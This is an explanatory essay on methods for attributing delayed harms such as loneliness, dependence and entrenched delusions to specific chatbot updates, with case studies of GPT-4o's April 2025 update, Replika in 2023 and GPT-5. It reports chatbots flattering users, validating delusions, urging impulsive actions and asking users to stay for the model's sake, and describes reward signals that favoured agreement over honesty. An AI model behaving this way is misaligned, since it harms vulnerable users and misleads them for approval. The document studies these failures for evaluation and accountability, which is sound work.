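# Attributing delayed harms to earlier changes in deployed AI systems

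## What it takes to show that an earlier change caused a later harm

Companies keep changing their AI chatbots after release. They may install new weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), train the existing ones further, rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything), turn on memory, or adjust a filter. Any such change that alters how the deployed system behaves is a *model update*.

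Some harms that people blame on chatbots take months to develop. Someone who starts confiding in a chatbot in January and can't get through an evening without it by June has probably talked to several versions of it. Attribution means finding out whether one of those updates caused the decline, and if so, which one. Developers need this to know what to undo, and courts need it to decide who is liable.

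The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue. This is weak reassurance, because the report also noted a lack of systematic studies, which could detect such an effect. It added that harms from AI are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risks.

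### The slow harms

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of ten "longitudinal effects", which grow, or only become visible, as people keep using a chatbot. It classifies them as socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic or clinical.

Four harms matter most here. Loneliness may grow if time with the chatbot replaces time with other people. Emotional dependence is a persistent need for the chatbot that interferes with the person's life. In the taxonomy, it appears only with sustained use. Delusions can become more fixed when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a false belief and the user returns with a stronger version of it, even though the same model handles the same content safely in a short exchange. People lose skills when they stop practising them, so no single session contains any sign of the loss.

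The *lag* between encountering a behaviour and suffering the resulting harm varies by harm, and nobody knows it in advance. For loss of skill alone, the evidence ranges from minutes to months. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people did worse at fractions without AI after having access to it for 10 to 15 minutes. It is not known whether this quick effect is the beginning of the slower one.

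### Four links

To claim that an update harmed people is to claim four things at once:

1. The developer made a change, on some date.
2. The change altered how the model behaves.
3. People met the altered behaviour.
4. Their outcome (their loneliness score, say) worsened by more than it would have without the change.

Evidence that a change altered a model's behaviour comes from testing the model. If the developer has kept a *snapshot*, a stored and dated version that still runs, a tester can give the old and new versions the same thousand prompts and count how often each gives a worrying reply. This comparison needs no human subjects and may take an afternoon. The behaviour most often suspected is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known example of a change that increased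 it.

This kind of counting works tolerably well. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, including promising unconditional agreement, presenting the model as better than human company, and asking users to stay for the model's sake. Averaged over the eight behaviours, their best detector had a precision of 0.86 (the share of its flags that were correct) and a recall of 0.76 (the share of true cases it caught). Only one human annotator labelled the test data. Every detector did noticeably worse at detecting the model's claims to have emotions.

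Akpinar and colleagues state explicitly that a flag is not itself a harm. Whether an affectionate reply hurts anyone depends on who reads it, how often, and what else is going on in their life, and telemetry (the usage data a service records automatically) does not contain that information. To show that behaviour led to harm, someone has to measure people, usually by questionnaire, over a period at least as long as the lag, and compare the results with something. Strong evidence about the model's behaviour cannot replace these measurements, even though it arrives months earlier and is much cheaper to collect.

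A model's behaviour affects a person's outcomes through *exposure*, which is how much of the behaviour the person met, and when. If a model starts to flatter users about their business plans, people who only ask it for recipes are not exposed. Hours of use may be the wrong measure of exposure. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial in which people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those with older accounts, but daily time spent using it made no difference to the size of the drop.

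### The outcome nobody gets to see

The fourth claim contains the phrase "than it would have", and most of the difficulty lies there. Statisticians handle it with *potential outcomes*. Take one user and one date, say six months after an update. Write Y(1) for her loneliness score on that date if she received the update, and Y(0) for her score on the same date if she had stayed on the old version. The causal effect of the update on her is

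Y(1) − Y(0).

Suppose a user would score 52 on a loneliness scale with an update and 47 without it. The update would then have made her five points lonelier. But we can observe only one of these scores, because she either received the update or did not. The other is a *counterfactual*, and no amount of data about her will supply it. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a widely used textbook, also begins with the effect on an individual before moving to averages.

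Holland also insisted that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. A trial that compares people who use a chatbot with people who don't estimates the effect of using the chatbot at all. It may find harm without showing whether the March version was worse than the February one.

He described two ways around the problem. One is to assume enough stability that the same unit can serve as its own comparison. When you flick a light switch and a lamp comes on, you conclude that the switch did it because you believe that the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark and that its earlier darkness does not affect what it does now. Every before-and-after comparison assumes that the outcome under the old condition does not depend on when you measure it, and that earlier exposure to the old condition does not affect the later outcome. Neither assumption is safe for a person using a chatbot.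 People get lonelier in some months than in others for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and half a year of conversations with the previous version can still affect them after the new one is released.

The other way is to give up on the individual and estimate an average over many people. Some receive the update, others do not, and the researcher compares the two groups' mean scores. This goes wrong if the groups differed to begin with. In symbols, the gap between the groups splits into two parts:

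E[Y | updated] − E[Y | not updated] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | updated] + ( E[Y(0) | updated] − E[Y(0) | not updated] )

E[…] means an average, and the bar means "among". The first term on the right is the average effect on those who got the update. The bracket is the gap that would have existed without it. Suppose an optional "companion mode" attracts lonely people. Its users average 57 on a loneliness scale and everyone else averages 45, but the users would have averaged 55 without the feature. The feature therefore caused 2 points of the observed 12-point gap.

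If a coin toss decides who gets the update, lonely people, heavy users and the recently divorced will be split about equally between the two groups. So will every other kind of person, including kinds the researcher never thought to ask about. Under the old version, the two groups would therefore have had the same average outcome, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Any gap beyond those chance differences is due to the update.

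A trial still estimates only an average effect. If an update raises loneliness by ten points in one user in ten and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is one point, which a modest trial would probably miss. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) also point out that averages can hide harm to subgroups, and add that searching subgroups for an effect produces unreliable findings unless the analysis is well designed.

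### How the wrong update takes the blame

Without random assignment, an analyst usually has a chart of some weekly count and a list of release dates. In an invented example, a company counts the users who newly report that they cannot cope without its chatbot, normally 100 a week. Update A ships in week 0. It makes the model clingier, and from then on, 50 of the people who encounter that behaviour each week report dependence eight weeks later. Update B ships in week 6 and is harmless.

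| Weeks | Updates in place | Cases caused by A | Cases caused by B | Total new cases per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −1 | neither | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 to 5 | A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 to 7 | A and B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 to 11 | A and B | 50 | 0 | 150 |

The analyst compares the six weeks before each release with the six weeks after it. The average is 100 both before and after A, so A appears harmless. For B, the average rises from 100 to 133. The increase begins two weeks after release, which seems a plausible delay, so the analyst wrongly attributes it to B instead of A.

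Acting on the chart may not reveal that it is misleading. If the company withdraws B in week 9, the count stays at 150, and someone will suggest that B did lasting damage. If it withdraws A at the start of week 12, the count still stays at 150 until the end of week 19, because people who encountered A's behaviour in weeks 4 to 11 have yet to report it. The delay makes it look, for a second time, as if A was not the cause.

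Knowing when each user started would help distinguish A from B. If B causes dependence within two weeks, people who opened an account in week 6 should begin to report it in week 8, like everyone else. If A causes it after eight weeks, they should not report it until week 14. This test assumes that newcomers are otherwise like established users, which they may not be. Lags also vary from person to person, so reports in a real series would rise gradually instead of jumping as they do here, and the rise could begin at almost any time relative to a release date.

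### Why chatbots are a hard case

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform for conversation with invented personas, twice, on average about twelve months apart. Unlike the analyst in the example, who knew both dates, the researchers had no access to the platform's record of model updates or moderation changes, so they could not determine whether or how the system had changed between surveys. A release can also itself affect users, apart from anything the new model goes on to do. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions around major releases, found that users perceive them as changes to a familiar system that affect trust, continuity and emotional attachment. Distress in the week after an update may be grief for the old version, which calls for a different remedy from harm that the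 new one causes gradually.

Users also choose how much they use an AI system, so their exposure can depend on a *confounder*, which is anything that affects both exposure and outcome and can therefore imitate a causal effect. With companion chatbots, an obvious candidate is having few social ties. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. Having few friends can lead a person to use the chatbot and can also make that person unhappy, whether or not the chatbot contributes.

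Sometimes the causation is reversed, and distress leads people to use a chatbot more. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more social chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, use did predict more isolation. The apparent direction therefore depends on the measure, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Reverse causation can make an update look harmful if, for example, a warmer version attracts new users who are already lonely. If 1,000 existing users average 40 on a loneliness scale and 200 newcomers average 60, the overall average rises to 43.3, although nobody has become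 lonelier.

People also drop out of studies, and not at random. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey by Zhang and colleagues, 439 answered the second. More than half of the original group were no longer active on the recruitment site, but heavier chatbot users were also less likely to return, with about 37% lower odds for each standard deviation of extra intensity. People with higher well-being were less likely to return as well, with about 27% lower odds per standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues applied a Heckman correction, which models each person's probability of returning and uses the result in the main analysis, but they acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from differences they did not observe. A developer's own logs have the same problem, because a user who quits in distress can look the same in them as one who quits out of boredom.

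Selective loss of participants can bias even a randomised experiment. Liu and colleagues assigned 191 people to work on fractions with AI and 163 to work without it, then took the AI away and tested everyone. They had decided to exclude anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the AI could solve three by asking it for the answers. The exclusions, which also covered failed attention checks, therefore removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the controls, and the controls who remained were probably the ones better at maths. The AI group solved 57% of the test problems, against 74% for the controls. A second experiment screened people with a test before any AI appeared and lost similar shares of both groups (12% and 13%). The gap shrank to about a third of its earlier size, 71% against 77%, but was still statistically significant. The experiments also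 differed in other ways, so uneven exclusion may not explain the whole drop.

Personalisation makes it harder to establish what each user was exposed to. When memory is on, what a user said in March shapes the replies in April, and Li and colleagues point out that a mistaken assumption about the user can persist in the same way as a useful preference. Two people using the same version on the same day can therefore see quite different behaviour. One person's chatbot can also change without an update. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which accumulated conversation alone was enough to bring out delusional replies. A tester who runs a snapshot with an empty history will miss that effect, and an analyst who records only each user's version number will count someone with two years of stored personal disclosures and someone who signed up yesterday as equally exposed.

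## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: tracing a behaviour to a training change

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The company then described how it had trained and tested the update. This account helps trace the change in behaviour to a change in training, but there is far less evidence linking that behaviour to anyone's later wellbeing.

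### Five days in April

The dates come from OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which takes effect without retraining. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an OpenAI statement from the same week.

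In less than a week, one person could have talked to the previous version, the new weights with their original prompt, the new weights with a corrected prompt, and the previous version again. To tell which of these someone was using, an analyst needs the time of each conversation as well as the model's name.

### What went into the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. For a typical update, engineers prepare many small changes to the training process, test each one separately, and then combine them into a single model.

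The training starts from a base model that has learned to predict text. Engineers train it on good example replies, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a reply is correct, safe or liked by users. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets, and the model's behaviour depends on these weights.

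The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so this signal could reward agreement. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

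Changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reply's total score is the sum of its scores on each signal, and that the primary signal gives an honest reply 3 points more than a flattering one. New signals A and B each give the flattering reply 2 points more than the honest one. If only one of them is added, the honest reply still scores 1 point higher overall, so training continues to favour it. If both are added, the flattering reply scores 1 point higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

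### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (stored sets of test questions), safety tests, hands-on trials by expert staff, and an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work.

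The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings showed that the training had worked but were little evidence of whether users were better off. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

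Some of the expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought releasing it despite the testers' concerns was the biggest mistake. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since none of the testers had explicitly named sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. A sycophancy test would have given OpenAI a firmer reason to wait. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding such tests to its release process, and it later announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would also routinely test new models for emotional reliance.

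### Retraining with one change left out

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not publish an experiment that confirms it. It could test the explanation by retraining the updated model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and counting how often each version gives a sycophantic reply to the same prompts. If sycophancy disappears when the thumbs signal is left out, that signal was necessary for the update to produce it.

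This can still mislead when changes interact. The table gives invented rates of sycophantic replies for two cases. In the first, both changes are needed to cause the problem, as in the example of signals A and B, while in the second either change is enough.

| Changes included | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| A only | 6% | 30% |
| B only | 6% | 30% |
| A and B | 30% | 30% |

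When both changes are needed, adding either A or B alone to the old recipe raises the rate by 1 point, but removing either from the full update lowers it by 24. The interaction, the part of the rise that neither change produces alone, is 30 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 23 points. The two removals add up to 48 points, although the whole update raised the rate by only 25. The percentage of the rise caused by A is therefore undefined without a rule for dividing the interaction. A developer who only wants to fix the model doesn't need such a rule, because removing either change is enough.

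When either of two changes, A or B, is enough to cause the behaviour, leaving out one at a time gives the wrong answer. The rate stays at 30% without A and at 30% without B, so both appear harmless. Their effect shows only when a model is trained without either.

Testing every combination of changes shows which ones caused the behaviour, but the number of combinations doubles with each added change. Three changes give 8 models and ten give 1,024. Removing the changes one at a time and in pairs is a reasonable compromise, and takes 55 retrained models for ten changes. It would miss a case in which any one of three changes is enough to cause the behaviour.

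Two training runs with the same recipe can produce somewhat different models, so each combination needs several runs. With 1,000 prompts per model, sampling error alone could also explain a difference between 5% and 6% in the share of replies counted. The experimenter also has to decide what "without the thumbs signal" means. It could mean deleting the signal and leaving the others unchanged, or giving its share of the total reward to the primary signal. These two counterfactuals may give different answers.

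Outsiders can't run this experiment on GPT-4o, because it requires the base model, the training data and the reward signals.

### Replaying the same conversation

An outsider can still compare finished versions of the model, and can do so with stored conversations instead of single prompts. The tester gives each version the same conversation up to the same user message and scores its reply. If the two versions are the ones immediately before and after an update, a difference larger than chance is due to something in that update.

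*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method to test five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Instant. A researcher on the team, which was from the City University of New York and King's College London, played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier GPT-5 model. The team then gave each model none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a test message, such as one in which the user proposed to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and several protective ones, such as directing the user to outside help.

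GPT-4o averaged 1.51 for risk and 0.37 for safety, against 0.12 and 2.35 for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it, while GPT-5.2 became slightly less risky and more protective. A test that used only opening messages would have missed much of the difference. But the study is small, with one reply per model for each combination of message and history, and the history came from one invented user. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticised it for covering only five models and building the conversation without a fixed script, and instead ran fifteen models on the same 30 scripted messages.

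The study compared the original GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, released almost a year before the sycophantic update, with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. OpenAI made many changes in the nineteen months between the two releases, and the comparison can't show which ones caused the difference in results. It does show that GPT-4o would go along with delusions long before April 2025.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations, which are harder to obtain. Its 589 excerpts, most of them about 20 messages long, came from the chat histories of 18 people who reported psychological harm after using chatbots. The tested model replied to each user message, and another model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming romantic attachment. The judge agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time. The share of replies in the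 "delusional" category rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

The same study shows why a fair replay test has to rerun both versions of a model. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% of the replies in the original transcripts, most of which GPT-4o had written. Part of the gap comes from selection. The researchers chose excerpts because the original replies were bad, and replies vary from one run to the next, so even the identical system would probably have done better on a second try. Moore and colleagues also suggest that the original chats may have involved a different system prompt, memory from other conversations or another variant of GPT-4o. An investigator who compares a new model's rerun with the old model's transcript will therefore find an improvement even if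 there hasn't been one.

### What the user would have answered

*DelusionEval* replays existing conversations without adding the tested model's replies to them. Suppose someone writes that his neighbours are sending him signals, the old version agrees, and he writes back more convinced. On replay, the new version asks whether he has been sleeping, but the next message it receives is still the one he wrote after the old version agreed, so we don't know how he would have responded to the question.

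Write p(v, h) for the share of harmful replies when version v continues conversation history h. The difference that users would experience between the versions has two parts:

p(new, h_new) − p(old, h_old) = [ p(new, h_old) − p(old, h_old) ] + [ p(new, h_new) − p(new, h_old) ]

Replaying stored conversations through a new version measures how its replies differ from the old version's when the history is the same. It misses the effect of the different conversations that the new version would have had. Suppose the old version gives harmful replies 50% of the time, and the new version gives them 30% of the time on the same histories but would give them 15% of the time in its own conversations. Replay would show a fall of 20 percentage points, when the real fall is 35. Replay can also underestimate the harm a new version does, because a more sycophantic version might lead a mild conversation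 towards harmful replies that the stored history would not have prompted.

Simulated users can avoid this problem because a second model plays the user and reacts to whatever the first one writes. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest such comparison in August 2026. The study ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model variants, and automated judges scored the results. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, while the newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%. *SimAI* (2026), a smaller study with 42 simulated users, also found that GPT-4o was the riskiest of the three models it tested.

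The drawback is that a model now writes the user's side of the conversation too. Transluce checked its simulations against anonymised data about how real people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, which should help. But *SimAI* left open whether its findings would hold with clinicians playing the user or in real conversations.

### One name, several versions

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets software send messages directly to a model. Most of the public uses an app, which may have a different system prompt, memory and extra filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with a simulated user. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred users to outside help 40 times more often. ChatGPT-5 showed more harmful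 behaviour in the app than through the API, but the difference was smaller. Within the app, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5.

An API test of GPT-4o can therefore be a poor guide to what users encountered, and it is hard to say whether the API version behaved better or worse. Kirgis and colleagues found the API version worse than the app, but the original transcripts in *DelusionEval* were worse than the API rerun. Transluce found that, apart from banners pointing to sources of help, the apps were not generally safer than the API. However, Transluce could not test GPT-4o in ChatGPT because OpenAI had already removed the model from the app.

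Kirgis and colleagues also tested the same API endpoint (the address to which software sends its requests) twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. In the apps, too, a model's name does not reliably identify the version in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that when GPT-5.6 Sol was updated in ChatGPT in August 2026, people using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the July version, which has the same name. To attribute a behaviour to an update, a researcher needs stored, dated snapshots of the model. OpenAI compared the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant in this way when it tested them for emotional reliance.

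### From the April version to its users

Even a perfect set of snapshots would not show whether the April update caused anyone lasting harm. Someone who used ChatGPT every day from January to June 2025 could have been exposed to the update on at most 6 of those 181 days. If each of those 6 days caused ten times as much harm as an ordinary day, together they would still account for only about a quarter of the total.

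This arithmetic holds only if harm builds up evenly, and it may not. For someone in crisis, one conversation could matter more than months of ordinary use. The rollback also didn't delete what the sycophantic version had already written. The GPT-4o snapshot in the study by Nicholls and colleagues gave much riskier replies when it continued a delusional conversation, even though another model had written the earlier replies. A user who carried on with an April conversation in May might therefore have received worse replies from the restored version than someone who started a new one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

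GPT-4o was already sycophantic before April, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Nicholls and colleagues note that reports of delusions linked to the model were infrequent until about a year after its release, by which time a series of updates had made it more sycophantic. They find the timing suggestive, but press coverage and lawsuits also drew more attention to such cases, so they can't tell whether the cases themselves became more common.

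No published study appears to have measured the later wellbeing of people who used the April version. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should count as a distinct condition, describes a causal link between chatbots and psychosis as not yet established. OpenAI briefly had a comparison group, the users in its A/B test who stayed on the old version. But once it had released the update to everyone, a questionnaire sent out that summer could only have compared people who had used the new version for slightly different lengths of time.

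## Replika in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025: comparing users' posts before and after an update

If nobody surveyed users before an update, their public posts may be the only dated record of how they felt. Reddit posts go back years and are timestamped, so a researcher can compare posts from the weeks before and after a change without the company's help. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for two updates that took something away from users, one to Replika and one to ChatGPT.

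### What the companies took away

Replika is a companion app made by Luka, and roughly half its users treat their chatbot as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023 the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic roleplay, a feature for paying subscribers, in every country without warning users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companion.

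On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. OpenAI had advertised the launch beforehand. The new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. After protests the company brought GPT-4o back as an option, then scheduled its final removal for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*.

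Each update is a *natural experiment*, a change outside the researcher's control that affects some people or periods but not others. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the two updates in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They collected 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums on Reddit, covering the 30 days before and after each update. A language model labelled each post's sentiment and emotion and flagged any mention of loss or mental health. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand. The table combines results from Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* and Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026).

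| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mention mental health | about 20% | about 15% |
| Typical emotions | lasting sadness | anger and surprise |
| Course over the next 30 days | above the earlier level on 29 days | immediate peak, then a faster decline, but still above the earlier level |

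El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* reports a rise in sadness of d = 2.67 for Replika and 1.41 for ChatGPT, where d is a difference measured in standard deviations. In the 2024 Replika paper, the standard deviations for changes in sentiment describe how much daily figures vary. If the same is true here, 2.67 means that posts were consistently sadder on the days after the update than on the days before, not that a typical user's sadness rose by 2.67 standard deviations.

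Infobae notes that the reaction faded faster where users had advance notice. But ChatGPT is also a general assistant, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o, while Replika's users waited seven weeks to get their old companions back. With only two events to compare, any of these differences could explain why one reaction faded faster.

The GPT-5 release also combined several changes. OpenAI introduced a new model, removed an old one, and took away users' ability to choose between them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o, from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% came from people who had built their work around it. About half of the posts that described the switch as forced demanded rights such as a choice of model, compared with 15% of posts with little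 or no such language. Grief and attachment stayed at about the same level regardless of how strongly posts described the switch as forced. Lai treats these comparisons as suggestive because the groups were small, but they are a good reason not to read every negative post as mourning.

### Comparing the series with its own trend

Setting 13% beside 38% assumes that, without the update, the share of negative posts would have stayed at 13%. An *interrupted time series* replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that the earlier trend would have continued. The standard model is

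Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T)·D_t

plus random error. Y_t is the outcome in week t, T is the week of the update, and D_t is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. The coefficients have these meanings:

- b0 is the level at week 0.
- b1 is the weekly change before the update.
- b2 is the immediate jump at the update.
- b3 is how much the weekly change differs after the update from what it was before.

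The counterfactual is the pre-update line, b0 + b1·t, extended past the update. The estimated effect in any later week t is therefore b2 + b3·(t − T).

Suppose 10% of posts are negative in week 0 and the share rises by 0.5 percentage points a week. An update in week 10 adds 12 points at once, and that increase then shrinks by 1 point a week. So b0 = 10, b1 = 0.5, b2 = 12 and b3 = −1.

| Week | Old trend continued | Observed | Effect of the update |
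|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 27% | 12 points |
| 14 | 17% | 25% | 8 points |
| 19 | 19.5% | 22.5% | 3 points |

The average is 12.25% over the ten weeks before the update and 24.75% over the ten weeks after it. The update accounts for only 7.5 of the 12.5 percentage points that a plain before-and-after comparison gives. The old trend would have produced the other 5 without the update.

A slow trend matters less over 30 days than over months, and is unlikely to explain a sudden rise of 13 or 25 points. A more serious problem with short series is that neighbouring days resemble each other. One angry thread can run for a week, so 30 daily figures hold less information than 30 independent ones, and ordinary t-tests like those in the 2024 paper make the result look more certain than it is. Analysts can use standard errors that allow for this similarity. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia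 and colleagues, 2026) used them to test for long-run trends.

A harm that takes time needs a different model. If the effect should begin L weeks after the update, the jump and the change of slope both move to week T + L:

Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_(t−L) + b3·(t − T − L)·D_(t−L)

With L = 8, the first eight weeks after the update count as part of the old trend. Because lags vary from person to person, most of the effect will probably appear in b3, and there may be no jump.

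This version is much less reliable because the analyst has to extend the old line further, which magnifies the effect of any error in its slope. An error of 0.2 points a week shifts the counterfactual by 0.4 points two weeks after an update, but by 5.2 points after 26 weeks. The developer will also have released other updates by then. Since nobody knows L in advance, an analyst who tries every value from 0 to 26 has 27 chances to find an effect that isn't there. Choosing L before looking at the data avoids this problem, but the chosen value may be wrong. The 30-day windows in the 2026 study were fine for a reaction that begins on the day of the update, but would have missed any that took two months to appear.

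### Four times as many posts

Users posted more often around both updates. In the 2024 paper's data, posts on the Replika forums rose from 93 a day before the update to 374 a day after it. Dai and colleagues counted about 700 posts a day on r/ChatGPT in the week of GPT-5's release, compared with a three-year average of 125.

A change in who posts can by itself change the percentages. Suppose regulars write 100 posts a day, 13% of them negative, both before and after an update. If the update brings 300 extra posts a day from people who hadn't been posting, and 46% of those are negative, the forum's overall negative share rises to 38%, even though the regulars are no unhappier. The newcomers may well be distressed users who normally only read, so the distress could still be real. But the rise would reflect who posted, and would be a poor measure of how much anyone had changed.

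A same-author analysis deals with this by keeping only accounts that posted in both periods and comparing each person's later posts with their earlier ones. It also counts each person once, however many posts they write. This looks feasible for Replika, where 3,784 people wrote 12,793 posts in two months, or about 3.4 each. It would be much harder for ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues' 137,154 posts came from 89,346 people, or about 1.5 each over three years, so few would have posted in both the month before GPT-5 and the month after. The method also leaves out anyone who quit without posting about it.

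Analyzing posts cannot show what share of all users suffered. Dai and colleagues found 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 in release week, and at least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT. An OpenAI study found such engagement in under 2% of ChatGPT messages. Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence that emotional uses matter more than their frequency suggests. The gap might also arise because people are more likely to post about losing a friend than about a spreadsheet error.

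### The news arrived on the same day

The 2024 paper dates the Replika update to 3 February, the day of the Italian order, so users may have been reacting partly to the news that a regulator had acted against their app. The forum's reaction could also have added to the number of posts counted as mentioning mental health problems. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, and discussion of such links contains the words used to search for those problems.

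De Freitas and colleagues found that the daily share of negative posts rose by 11 points on average after 3 February 2023, but fell by 1 point after the same date in 2022. It fell by 4 points after Replika released a feature called "Ask Replika" in June 2023. These results make a seasonal pattern unlikely and show that Replika's users don't react badly to every update. The comparisons can't separate the effect of removing erotic roleplay from the effect of the publicity around it, because both happened only in February 2023.

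A comparison forum could help, ideally one for another companion app whose users read the same news but kept their companions unchanged. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed one. If the share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points on the Replika forums and by 5 on the comparison forum, the estimated effect of the update would be 20 points. This assumes that the two forums would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that upset Replika users did not move to the comparison forum and complain there.

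Good comparison groups are hard to find. Replika's free users had never had erotic roleplay, but they seem to have been affected too, since users reported changes in their companions' personalities. For GPT-5, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people in relationships with chatbots, would make a poor comparison group because its members were also exposed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that relationships with ChatGPT and coping with model updates were two of the forum's six main themes. The forum would be more useful for testing whether losing a companion caused the distress. If it did, posts there should have worsened more than posts on r/ChatGPT.

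Analysts can use placebo dates to check whether a jump in the mood of a forum's posts is larger than the usual fluctuations. They pretend that an update happened on each of, say, 200 ordinary days and measure the jump each time. If only 2 of the 200 jumps are as large as the one after the real update, chance is a poor explanation, but publicity on the real date could still have caused the real jump.

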